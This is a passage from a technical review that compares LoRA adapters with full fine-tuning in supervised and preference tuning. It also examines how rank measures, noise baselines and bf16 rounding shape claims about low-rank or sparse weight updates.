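| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| Code, continued pretraining | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 20.3 | 29.3 |

In continued pretraining, even rank 256 fell well short of full fine-tuning, and lower ranks did worse. On code, the rank-256 adapter needed 20 billion tokens to roughly match the score that full fine-tuning had reached with 4 billion, which is consistent with slower learning. The mathematics result looks more like a limit on what the adapter can learn, because its best score, at 16 billion tokens, was still below what full fine-tuning had reached at 4 billion, although the last few billion tokens were repeats.

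Adapters did better in instruction tuning, but only at high ranks. After four passes through the code data, rank 16 scored 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7%, well below the 49.7% that full fine-tuning eventually reached. On mathematics, rank 64 scored 62.4%, nearly matching full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues suggest that mathematics problems written in English are closer than code to the model's pretraining data.

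The storage estimate explains some of these gaps but not others. A LoRA adapter on every matrix of Llama-2-7B has about 2.5 million parameters per unit of rank, so at 2 bits per parameter it can hold about 80 million bits at rank 16, 320 million at rank 64 and 1.3 billion at rank 256. Twenty billion tokens of raw text would exceed the capacity of all three. The estimate also roughly matches the timing on code, where the ranks separated clearly after the first billion tokens. But the code instruction dataset has only 73 million tokens, so by this estimate a rank-64 adapter had about four times the storage it needed, and it still trailed by 8 points. Either code is hard to learn quickly within a rank limit, for reasons unrelated to storage, or something else in the set-up limited the smaller adapters.

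Biderman and colleagues also trained on Tülu-v2-mix, which combines conversations with many other kinds of task. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on this dataset in chat quality, school mathematics and general knowledge, even at lower ranks. This experiment is their closest to preference tuning, which also uses broad conversational data. They note that an earlier team got a worse result on the same dataset with QLoRA, which trains LoRA adapters on a compressed copy of the model, so it isn't certain that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on this data.

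Biderman and colleagues then examined the weight changes from full fine-tuning to see whether an adapter could have approximated them. In continued pretraining on code, capturing 90% of a weight change's energy required a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical adapter. The required rank grew with more data and was higher in the feed-forward matrices than in the attention matrices. This difference in rank may not explain why the adapters lagged, because the required rank was already this high at the first checkpoint, after 0.25 billion tokens, when adapters of different ranks did not yet clearly differ in performance. They also caution that full fine-tuning's high-rank solution does not rule out a good low-rank one, and they did not examine weight changes from instruction tuning.

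Although the adapters lagged on the new task, they usually lost less of the model's general ability, which the team measured with multiple-choice tests of common sense and science. After instruction tuning on code, the average score on these tests was 50.9% for a rank-64 adapter and 41.4% for full fine-tuning. Part of this difference arises because a model that learns less also changes less. However, the rank-256 adapter learned as much code as full fine-tuning and still forgot less. On mathematics, full fine-tuning offered a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

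### Adapters on the wrong matrices

Hu and colleagues put their original adapters on the attention matrices only, and many later projects did the same. Thinking Machines compared this with putting adapters on the feed-forward matrices of Llama-3.1-8B. A rank-128 feed-forward adapter, with about 240 million trainable parameters, did better than a rank-256 attention adapter with about 250 million. Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones brought no further gain. Attention-only adapters also did worse on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks, and on a small subset of the reasoning data, where capacity was unlikely to be the problem.

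Biderman and colleagues found that attention-only adapters scored below feed-forward adapters on code at all three ranks they tested. When both were present, the feed-forward adapters accounted for most of the gain.

A short calculation suggests why coverage matters so much. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix $W$. Because $B$ starts at zero, the first plain gradient step changes only $B$, and the resulting change in the weights is

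$$\Delta W = -\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 G\,A^{\top}A$$

The matrix $A$ is random, so $A^{\top}A$ is on average a multiple of the identity matrix, and the expected change is a rescaled copy of the full fine-tuning step $-\eta G$. An adapter therefore starts by moving each matrix it covers in the same direction, on average, as full fine-tuning would. A matrix without an adapter doesn't change, so leaving out the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the model's parameters, removes most of the step. Thinking Machines makes a similar argument using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one token changes the prediction of another.

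### Large batches

On a 10,000-example subset of OpenThoughts 3, Thinking Machines found that LoRA's loss rose faster than full fine-tuning's as the batch size (the number of examples in each training step) increased. At a batch size of 32, the gap was small and shrank during training, but at large batch sizes it persisted. Using a higher rank did not change this. The team suspects that the product $BA$ is harder to optimise than a single matrix.

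An adapter's slow start may also contribute. While $B$ is close to zero, changes to $A$ have almost no effect, so the adapter's effective learning rate rises as $B$ grows. One pass through 10,000 examples takes 313 steps at a batch size of 32 but only 40 at a batch size of 256, so an adapter would spend a larger share of its run in this slow phase at large batch sizes.

LoRA sometimes loses accuracy at large batch sizes because the learning rate hasn't been retuned. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) trained rank-128 adapters for a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics problems. At a learning rate of 0.0002, LoRA's accuracy fell from 20.0% to 15.9% as the batch size rose from 16 to 128. Raising the learning rate to about 0.0011 at batch size 128 brought accuracy back to 20.3%. At still larger batch sizes, the best score began to fall even with a tuned rate.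 Lee and colleagues did not run full fine-tuning, so their experiment can't show whether that decline is specific to adapters.

*Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) found that the best batch size for LoRA depends on the size of the dataset and hardly at all on the rank. This agrees with Thinking Machines' finding that a higher rank does not help when LoRA lags at large batch sizes. In Thinking Machines' experiments, full fine-tuning and LoRA both did best at small batch sizes, so a developer who is free to choose the batch size can largely avoid the problem.

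### The tenfold learning-rate rule

Thinking Machines found a tenfold gap between the best learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning in supervised runs as well as in reinforcement learning. The team swept the learning rate for both methods on 14 Llama and Qwen models and fitted a formula to the results, which gave a ratio of 9.8 regardless of model size. Biderman and colleagues had also found a ratio of about ten. For very short runs, of up to about 100 steps, a ratio of around 15 seemed to work better, which makes sense if the adapter learns slowly at first.

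Nobody has a satisfactory explanation for the measured ratio. Thinking Machines' attempt to derive it gives the model's width divided by $2\alpha$, which is 64 for a width of 4,096 and $\alpha = 32$. Unlike the measured ratio, the derived one grows with model size.

Later work suggests that the factor of ten is specific to one recipe. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a median ratio of about 33 in both Llama and Qwen models. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* reversed the usual initialization, setting $B$ randomly and $A$ to zero, and kept the multiplier on $BA$ constant. The best learning rate was then about the same as for full fine-tuning, regardless of rank.

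The scaling constant $\alpha$ matters too. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) repeated the supervised sweep on 100,000 Tulu 3 examples with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and confirmed the tenfold ratio at $\alpha = 16$. As $\alpha$ increased, the best learning rate and the best loss both fell, and the loss fell especially at high ranks. At the learning rate that suited full fine-tuning, the best $\alpha$ was at least 256 and grew with the square root of the rank. This conflicts with the result from Thinking Machines, which could not improve on $\alpha = 32$.

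The two parameters are closely related. With the Adam optimiser, the size of a weight's step depends on the learning rate and hardly at all on the size of its gradient. Multiplying $\alpha$ by ten and dividing the learning rate of $B$ by ten therefore leaves the training process unchanged. If the developer also divides the learning rate of $A$ by ten, $A$ moves ten times more slowly relative to its starting values. The disagreement over $\alpha$ is therefore about whether $A$ should learn more slowly than $B$, as LoRA+ proposes. Biderman and colleagues favour a large $\alpha$ at high rank, having found that at rank 256, $\alpha = 512$ did much better than $\alpha = 32$ at every learning rate they tried. If they are right, Thinking Machines' high-rank adapters may not have been at their best either.

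An untuned learning rate can by itself produce a gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. At conventional learning rates, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* found LoRA about 2 points behind full fine-tuning at detecting unsafe prompts. The team then repeated the comparison at the best rate for each method, with 15 new runs per method. LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%. The 90% confidence interval for full fine-tuning's lead ran from −0.75 to 0.00 points, well inside the team's 2-point margin. The learning rate was the only training setting that changed, and the rank was 16 throughout.

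Lee and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that proposed or studied improved versions of LoRA and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. When they tuned it for ordinary LoRA and nine variants, the methods' best scores were all within 1 or 2 points of one another. PiSSA did as well as the rest once it had a lower learning rate, in one case a tenth of LoRA's. The tests were all supervised, but they make it more likely that PiSSA's collapse in Yin and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs came from the shared learning rate.

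Tuning does not always remove the gap. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* compared the best runs of each method on the same model, dataset and batch size, and in all 72 comparisons LoRA's loss was no lower than full fine-tuning's. A result this consistent is unlikely to be noise, but the gaps were small, with the median adapter achieving 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The adapters were large, with 3% to 13% of the model's parameters, so the result provides little evidence about rank 1.

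### What the model has to write

The most surprising result in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* is that LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning when the training target included a reason for the verdict. The team also trained a 400-million-parameter model to generate its verdict as text, at the conventional learning rates. When the target was just "safe" or "unsafe", LoRA scored 2.65 points below full fine-tuning. When the target also included a one-sentence reason, the two methods scored 82.7% and 82.6%, a gain of 4.0 points for LoRA and 1.3 for full fine-tuning. Because the reason came after the verdict, it could only have helped during training.

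The team had predicted the opposite. A longer target contains more to learn, so the gap should have widened if capacity had been the bottleneck. A meaningless sentence of the same length did not help, so the improvement did not come from the extra tokens alone. Perhaps a single word per example gives the adapter a poor training signal, and a relevant reason improves it. However, the team did not tune the learning rates for this model, and better rates might have closed the gap without adding reasons to the targets.

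### Whether preference datasets are large enough to matter

The size of a DPO dataset depends on whether one counts its preference labels or the tokens in its responses. The labels on Olmo 3's 200,000 preference pairs contain about a thirtieth of the information that a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model can store. But the responses total roughly 200 million tokens, several times the amount of text at which Baseten's rank-4 adapter and Biderman and colleagues' rank-16 adapter fell behind. Storing one bit for each of these tokens would take a rank of about 33.

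If storage is what matters, the required rank should fall between these two figures. DPO does not require the model to memorise the responses in its dataset, so the required rank is probably much closer to the lower figure, especially for datasets like the one in *Tülu 3*, which includes responses from the model being trained.

No large DPO or RLHF run appears to have shown a well-tuned adapter falling behind full fine-tuning because the preference dataset was too big for it, but hardly anyone has made the comparison. For example, the *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024) describes DPO with rank-32 adapters on all the linear layers. The 8-billion-parameter model improved slightly on most benchmarks, but the larger models gained so little that the team kept their SFT checkpoints instead. Because the team did not also run DPO with full fine-tuning, it is unclear whether the adapters limited DPO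 or the larger models had little left to gain.

The closest thing to a counterexample comes from a small model trained on a large dataset. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, using about 283,000 labelled examples. They turned each label into a preference pair, with the correct answer preferred to the wrong one. After SFT and then DPO, full fine-tuning scored 90.05%, slightly above the 88.48% of a rank-8 adapter.

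But the adapter was already behind when DPO began. After SFT alone, full fine-tuning scored 89.87% and the adapter 87.70%. DPO added 0.18 points to full fine-tuning and 0.78 to the adapter. The gap narrowed even though Feng and Yang had selected the DPO learning rate with full fine-tuning, and by the tenfold rule that rate would be too low for an adapter. Each result comes from a single run, so differences this small may be noise.

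Their DPO task was also barely preference tuning. The loss that Feng and Yang give leaves out the reference model. If a model has only two possible answers, with probabilities $p_w$ and $p_l$ that add up to 1, then

$$\sigma(\log p_w - \log p_l) = \frac{p_w}{p_w + p_l} = p_w$$

With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss would therefore be $-\log p_w$, which is the supervised loss. Their value of $\beta = 0.2$ softens this loss without adding new information, so the deficit is evidence about supervised classification. Part-way through SFT, the three ranks they tried scored 85.7% (rank 4), 86.3% (rank 8) and 85.2% (rank 16), which does not suggest that a higher rank would have removed the deficit.

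Sidahmed and colleagues found the clearest shortfalls in RLHF on questions about images and with their smallest model. Adapter placement may explain these shortfalls. They put all their adapters on the attention matrices, where supervised adapters do worst and extra rank helps least. Putting adapters of the same size on the feed-forward matrices would show whether rank contributed to the shortfalls.

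## What effective rank measures, and against what baseline

Mukherjee and colleagues report a rank over 99% of the maximum for the deltas of full fine-tuning, while Biderman and colleagues count the directions that hold 90% of the deltas' energy. These are different measures, and the measures in common use can give values that differ by a factor of 90 for the same matrix.

### Five measures on one matrix

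A delta has singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, and direction $i$ has an energy share of $p_i = \sigma_i^2/\sum_j \sigma_j^2$. If a 1,000 by 1,000 delta has one singular value of 10 and 999 singular values of 1, its total energy is 100 + 999 = 1,099. The strongest direction has 9.1% of that energy, and each of the others has 0.09%.

The threshold count is the number of singular values that reach some fraction $\tau$ of the largest:

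$$\#\{i : \sigma_i \ge \tau\,\sigma_1\}$$

At $\tau = 1\%$ the cutoff is 0.1, and all 1,000 directions count. All of them still count at 10%, but only one does at 11%. Software that computes the rank of a matrix also applies a cutoff, usually a tiny one that depends on the precision of the stored numbers. Altaf (2026) points out in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* that Mukherjee and colleagues counted directions in this way without stating their cutoff.

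The energy rank is the smallest number of directions that together hold a share $\theta$ of the energy:

$$k_\theta = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ge \theta\Big\}$$

For $\theta = 90\%$, the directions must account for 989.1 units of energy. The strongest accounts for 100 and each of the others for 1, so 891 directions are needed. For $\theta = 50\%$, 451 are needed. *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026) applies this measure to data from simulated networks, but adds two measures without a threshold because any choice of $\theta$ is arbitrary.

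One threshold-free measure is the entropy effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, introduced for signal processing:

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i\log q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

The effective rank is the number of equally strong directions that would have the same entropy, which is how Del Giudice (2020) explains measures of this kind. The example has an effective rank of 986.

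Roy and Vetterli compute the shares $q_i$ from the singular values themselves, not their squares, so the strongest direction gets a share of only 1%. Others, including Kazakov and Javat for their trained adapters, put the energy shares $p_i$ into the same formula, which gives 723 for the example. Two papers could therefore report values of "effective rank" for the same matrix that differ by more than a quarter.

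The participation ratio squares the energy shares before adding them up:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2} = \frac{\big(\sum_i\sigma_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}$$

In the example, this is 1,099² divided by 10,999, or about 110. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) applies both measures to the variety in language models' answers and notes that the entropy measure is more sensitive to the tail of weak directions.

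The stable rank is the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction:

$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{1}{p_1}$$

The example's stable rank is 1,099/100, or about 11. Rudelson and Vershynin, in *Sampling from large matrices*, used stable rank in place of the exact rank because small changes to a matrix barely affect it. If the 999 weak singular values shrank from 1 to 0.001, the exact rank would still be 1,000, but the stable rank would fall to almost exactly 1.

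The term "numerical rank" is also ambiguous. Rudelson and Vershynin use it for the stable rank, whereas *Covariance Kernels on Unordered Pair Spaces* (2026) uses it for the number of directions above a tolerance. The example has a numerical rank of 11 under the first definition and 1,000 under the second.

### One family of measures

The threshold count, the participation ratio and the stable rank look unrelated, but they all come from one formula, the exponential of the Rényi entropy:

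$$R_\alpha = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The order $\alpha$ controls how heavily $R_\alpha$ weights the strongest directions. At order 0, every nonzero share becomes 1, so $R_0$ is the number of nonzero directions. The threshold count is similar but includes only directions above a cutoff. At order 2, the formula is the participation ratio. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the largest share dominates the sum, so $R_\alpha$ behaves like $p_1^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$ and tends to $1/p_1$, the stable rank. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) uses the same identities for orders 2 and infinity to study how weight matrices change in training.

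The formula would divide by zero at order 1, but as the order approaches 1 it approaches the entropy measure computed with energy shares. Roy and Vetterli's version is similar but falls outside the family because it uses unsquared singular values. The 90% energy rank is also outside the family.

In the example, the strongest direction has 100 times the energy of any other. Raising the energies to the power $\alpha$ turns this ratio into $100^\alpha$.

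| Order $\alpha$ | Strongest direction's energy to the power $\alpha$ | Sum for the other 999 directions | $R_\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 999 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 999 | 723 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 999 | 110 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 999 | 36 |
| Infinity | outweighs the rest completely | negligible | 11 |

The strongest direction contributes one thousandth of the total at order 0, but ten times as much as all the others combined at order 2. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) describes the same pattern, with small singular values contributing more at lower orders.

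For any matrix, $R_\alpha$ never increases as the order increases. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows one case of this, in which the participation ratio cannot exceed the entropy measure for the same shares. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers, 2022) shows that the stable rank never exceeds Roy and Vetterli's effective rank, which never exceeds the exact rank. Reporting a low stable rank and a high threshold count for the same delta is therefore not a finding by itself, because the same would be true of almost any matrix.

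A low stable rank also doesn't mean that a few directions are enough to approximate the matrix. Suppose a second delta has one singular value of 10, ten of about 9.995 and the rest zero. Its total energy is also 1,099, so it has the same stable rank as the example. Its 11 strongest directions hold all of its energy, while the example's 11 strongest hold only 10%. The stable rank doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the strongest direction and the total, not on how the remaining energy is divided. The energy rank is more relevant for approximating a matrix, although energy is only a rough guide to behaviour.

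### What a random matrix scores

These values mean little without a comparison. The usual baseline is a noise matrix of the same shape, whose entries are independent random numbers. Such a matrix has no preferred direction, but its singular values are far from equal.

Suppose an $m$ by $n$ matrix has random entries with mean 0 and variance 1. Each entry adds 1 to the expected energy, so the total is about $mn$. The largest singular value is close to $\sqrt m + \sqrt n$ when the matrix is large. This is the Bai–Yin law, and *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) also gives a version for matrices of finite size with Gaussian entries. Dividing the total energy by the square of the largest singular value gives the stable rank of noise:

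$$\mathrm{sr}_{\mathrm{noise}} \approx \frac{mn}{(\sqrt m+\sqrt n)^2}$$

Multiplying every entry by the same nonzero constant doesn't change the stable rank, because it scales both energies equally. For a square matrix, the formula gives a quarter of the maximum rank, or 1,024 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. A stable rank of 1,000 in such a matrix is therefore about what noise would produce, although it might seem low compared with the maximum of 4,096.

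The other measures also have baseline values for noise. In a large square random matrix, the histogram of singular values is shaped like a quarter of an ellipse, highest near zero and falling to nothing at the largest value. We can use this curve to calculate all five measures for a 1,000 by 1,000 noise matrix and compare them with the example.

| Measure | Example | Noise of the same shape |
|---|---|---|
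| Threshold count at 1% | 1,000 | 987 |
| Entropy effective rank | 986 | 805 |
| 90% energy rank | 891 | 510 |
| Participation ratio | 110 | 500 |
| Stable rank | 11 | 250 |

The example scores higher than noise on the first three measures because its 999 equal singular values are more even than those of a random matrix. Its participation ratio is about a fifth of the noise value, and its stable rank is less than a twentieth. The delta is therefore more diffuse than noise by some measures and far more concentrated by others.

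The noise baseline also depends on the shape of the matrix. Stable rank is 25% of the maximum for square noise, but 49% for noise shaped like the feed-forward matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B (4,864 by 896). For the model's value matrices (128 by 896), the formula gives 53%. Altaf found that after supervised fine-tuning, the deltas of these value matrices had a stable rank of 25% of the maximum. That would look like noise against the square baseline, but it is less than half the correct baseline for this shape.

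### How far a real delta is from noise

Altaf tested how much the choice of measure matters. In the main experiment, Altaf fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, for three passes over 10,000 instruction examples. For the noise baseline, Altaf subtracted one random initialisation of the same model from another, and the stable rank of the result closely matched the formula for every matrix shape. The values below are percentages of the maximum rank, averaged over all 168 attention and feed-forward matrices.

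| Measure | Supervised delta (%) | Noise (%) | Delta's shortfall from noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count at 1% | 97.3 | 99.6 | 2 |
| Entropy effective rank | 81.6 | 92.8 | 12 |
| 90% energy rank | 54.1 | 71.6 | 24 |
| Participation ratio | 38.1 | 75.4 | 49 |
| Stable rank | 9.7 | 43.6 | 78 |

This delta is almost indistinguishable from a random matrix by the threshold count, but it is 4.5 times as concentrated by stable rank. Its strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy on average, compared with 0.6% in noise. The threshold count is still high because nearly 96% of the energy lies in other directions, mostly in a long tail of weaker ones.

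A single outlier direction does not explain the low stable rank. When Altaf removed the strongest direction from every matrix, the delta's stable rank rose only to 12.6%, compared with 44.0% for noise.

The threshold count also depends on the cutoff, as in the worked example, so a paper could correctly report different counts for the same delta. When the cutoff rose from 1% to 10% of the largest singular value, the Qwen delta's count went from 2% below the count for noise to 18% below. On a second small model, SmolLM2-360M, the same change reduced the delta's count from 95% of the maximum to 46%, while the count for noise fell only from 99.6% to 96.4%.

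These gaps are best used to compare different deltas on the same measure. The measures have different scales, so the 78% gap is not a more correct distance from noise than the 2% gap. A threshold count that starts at 99.6% for noise does not fall much unless the spectrum is very lopsided. Altaf acknowledges that the gap should grow with the order for any spectrum whose strongest directions stand out more than those of noise, and does not recommend stable rank over the other measures.

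The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its own training runs used models with at most half a billion parameters, so it is weak evidence for any general claim about how large the gaps are. But anyone can check that the measures disagree by calculating them on a published pair of checkpoints, and Altaf found the same pattern in thirteen released pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Rounding in the stored weights may have inflated the count of directions for a few of those pairs.

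### Why beating noise is not enough

There is no reason to call a delta concentrated unless it scores below noise on at least one measure. Meeting this condition proves very little, though, because almost every delta produced by training meets it.

The pretrained weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B have a stable rank of 17.8% of the maximum, also well under the noise value of 43.6%, which makes them a stricter baseline than noise. The supervised delta has a lower stable rank than the pretrained weights on average, but the two are about the same in the matrices that produce the output of each feed-forward block.

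In a more worrying case, Altaf made the easy mistake of subtracting the released base version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, from the released supervised version. The two sets of weights had a cosine similarity of zero. They did not even share a random initialisation, so the difference between them did not come from fine-tuning. Yet its stable rank was 7.7% of the maximum, compared with 33.6% for noise and 8.0% for the real delta, which Altaf computed after finding the correct parent checkpoint. Altaf caught the error by comparing the two sets of weights directly, and could not have caught it with any rank measure.

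A concentrated delta also doesn't show what the model learned. Altaf trained the same Qwen model on Wikipedia articles with the same optimiser settings and about the same number of tokens. The resulting delta had a stable rank of 9.3%, against 9.7% for the instruction data. Wikipedia articles with the words in random order gave 4.2%, the most concentrated delta, although such text teaches little beyond how common each word is. Altaf has no explanation for this, but it means that concentration isn't a reliable sign of a focused, meaningful change. A claim about instruction following or preferences therefore needs a control run on data that teaches neither, and Altaf's DPO experiment included one.

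The opposite inference also fails, because a delta can contain a meaningful direction that doesn't show up in its spectrum. Thibeault and colleagues describe a standard result for adding one real direction of strength $s$ to a large square noise matrix, scaled so that its largest singular value is about 2. If $s$ is greater than 1, the combined matrix has a singular value above the noise, at about $s + 1/s$, so a direction of strength 3 appears at about 3.33. If $s$ is less than 1, the spectrum looks the same as it would without the added direction.

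Some methods nevertheless treat the noise-like part of a delta as disposable. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), which tries to restore abilities that a model lost in fine-tuning, assumes that each delta is the sum of a low-rank task signal and a remainder that behaves statistically like a random matrix. This may work well as an approximation. But a spectrum records only how strong the directions are, not where they point, so a remainder with the spectrum of noise could still affect the model's behaviour. The only way to find out is to remove the remainder and test the model.

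### Why measuring the whole matrix misses the change

Some studies measure the effective rank of the full weight matrix before and after training, instead of the effective rank of the delta. This discards most of the information about the change. The reason is Weyl's inequality, a theorem that limits how far adding one matrix can move the singular values of another:

$$|\sigma_i(W+\Delta W) - \sigma_i(W)| \le \sigma_1(\Delta W) \quad \text{for every } i$$

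Adding the delta to $W$ changes each singular value of $W$ by at most the delta's largest singular value. Suppose the singular values of $W$ range from 1 to 50, and the delta is the worked example divided by 100, with one singular value of 0.1 and 999 of 0.01. Then the largest singular value of $W$ can change by at most 0.2% and the smallest by at most 10%. The same limits apply to a rank-1 delta with a singular value of 0.1, so you can't tell from a nearly unchanged spectrum of $W$ whether the delta has rank 1 or rank 1000.

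According to Altaf, Biderman and colleagues found that the spectrum of a fully fine-tuned weight matrix looks like that of the pretrained matrix $W$ plus a little Gaussian noise. But if the delta and the noise are both small compared with $W$, the two spectra have to look alike, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the delta itself is like noise.

Weyl's inequality still allows the smallest singular values of $W$ to change a lot relative to their size, and if enough of them did, the effective rank of $W$ might change noticeably. Altaf tested this on Qwen3-0.6B by comparing its real post-training delta with a random one of the same overall size in every matrix. The real delta changed Roy and Vetterli's effective rank of $W$ by 0.13% on average, and the random one by 0.50%.

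Both changes are tiny, but they affected the model very differently. The base model solved 59.5% of the GSM8K problems. After Altaf added the random delta, it solved 4.1% in one draw and 4.8% in another. The real delta produced the released instruction-following model, which solved 64.5% with its own prompt format. The effective rank of $W$ can therefore stay nearly constant whether a change is useful or ruinous, so its stability is poor evidence that post-training is superficial. The experiment covers one small model and one test, but a drop of about 55 points is far too large to be noise.

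A weight matrix can change drastically while its effective rank stays the same. Roy and Vetterli proved that rotating a matrix's outputs or swapping two of its rows does not change its effective rank. Randomly shuffling all the rows of a weight matrix $W$ would send nearly every output to the wrong place in the network, but its singular values, and therefore its effective rank, would stay the same.

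## The spectra of deltas left by full preference tuning

Mukherjee and colleagues compared released models that had been fully fine-tuned with DPO or reinforcement learning to their starting checkpoints. Most of the stored weights had not changed, yet the deltas had almost the maximum rank. Later experiments that kept the weights at higher precision suggest that rounding creates most of this sparsity. The high rank is real, but a few singular values are much larger than the rest.

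### Sparse changes of almost full rank

Mukherjee and colleagues measured update sparsity, the share of stored weights that are the same before and after training. They counted two values as the same if they differed by at most 0.00001. For four of the models, they also averaged the rank of the deltas across all weight matrices.

| Model | Method | Weights unchanged (%) | Mean rank (% of maximum) |
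|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4 | 99.8 |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2 | not reported |
| Llama-3 8B | KTO | 81.2 | 99.2 |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0 | not reported |
| Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8 | not reported |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5 | 99.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0 | not reported |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0 | 99.5 |

KTO learns from single responses marked as good or bad instead of from pairs. PRIME is a reinforcement learning method that also rewards the steps of a solution. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more of the weights, leaving only 6% to 15% unchanged.

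A weight change can be sparse without having low rank. Suppose training changes only the 4,096 diagonal entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Over 99.9% of the weights stay the same, but each diagonal entry connects a different input to a different output, so the delta has rank 4,096. If training instead changes the 4,096 entries of a single column, the delta is just as sparse but has rank 1.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated their DPO and PRIME runs from the same starting points, freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The new DPO model averaged 41.9% on five reasoning tests, compared with 40.3% for the first, so training evidently did not need the frozen weights. The two DPO models also matched on 94.0% of their weights, but this includes the frozen weights, which match automatically and made up 63% of the total in similar DPO runs by the same team. With a tolerance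 of 0.0001, all the weights matched, but DPO usually moves weights by less than that, so even the starting model might have passed this test.

DPO does not always leave a sparse delta. In Zephyr 7B, it left only about 7% of the weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues think the main factor is how closely the training text resembles what the model would write itself. In support of this, supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run made little difference, lowering the sparsity only from 69.8% to 68.8%.

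### How rounding creates sparsity and adds rank

Most released models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. A stored weight of that size changes only if training moves it by more than half the gap, about 0.00006. The gap shrinks with the weight, so a weight near 0.001 needs to move by only about 0.000004 to change.

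Some training software keeps the weights in bf16 and rounds them after every step. With Adam, a step is about as large as the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a single step is about 60 times too small to change a weight of 0.02, so the weight would not change even after 1,000 steps in the same direction. In a copy of the weights kept in fp32, a 32-bit format, those steps would add up to a change of 0.001, about eight times the spacing between adjacent bf16 values near 0.02.

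*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured this effect on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Training directly in bf16 left 99% of the weights unchanged at a learning rate of 0.0000005 and 36% to 46% unchanged at a rate 100 times higher. Altaf had the same problem in a first round of experiments, where 77% to 98% of the weights never changed, and kept the weights in fp32 afterward.

Even if training uses fp32, saving the finished model in bf16 rounds the weights once at the end. This hides small changes and can raise the rank at the same time. Suppose storage allows only whole numbers, and training changes four weights by the rank-1 delta on the left:

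$$\begin{pmatrix}0.3 & 0.9\\ 0.6 & 1.8\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

The second row of the true delta is twice the first. After rounding, one of the four weights appears unchanged and the rows are no longer multiples of each other, so the stored delta has rank 2. In a large matrix, the rounding errors behave like small random noise, which makes almost all the zero singular values slightly positive. In principle, rounding could therefore give a dense rank-1 delta both the sparsity and the near-full rank that Mukherjee and colleagues found.

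When Altaf fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B with DPO in fp32, at most 0.001% of the weights stayed the same, so the sparsity disappeared. But 96.6% of the singular values were still at least 1% of the largest, so storage precision can't explain the near-full rank, at least in this model.

Starting from the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, Shiromani repeated the published DPO recipe twice with fp32 weights and then rounded the results to bf16. The rounded models shared 47.8% and 47.9% of their weights with the SFT checkpoint, and the released DPO model shares 47.9%. Rounding once after training is therefore enough to reproduce the sparsity of the released model's weight changes.

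The measured sparsity also depends on how researchers count unchanged weights. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed tolerance of 0.00001 and found that 77.4% of the weights in DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model trained with GRPO, had not changed. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical, and found 53.8% for the same pair of checkpoints. The fixed tolerance misses changes to small weights. For example, it counts a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 as unchanged, although bf16 has more than 100 values between the two. Identical values always fall within the tolerance, so for models stored in bf16 a fixed tolerance can only overstate the sparsity.

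By the stricter count, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged in the models that Zhu and colleagues examined, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 19% unchanged. So the two kinds of training do differ, even though the percentages depend on the storage format.

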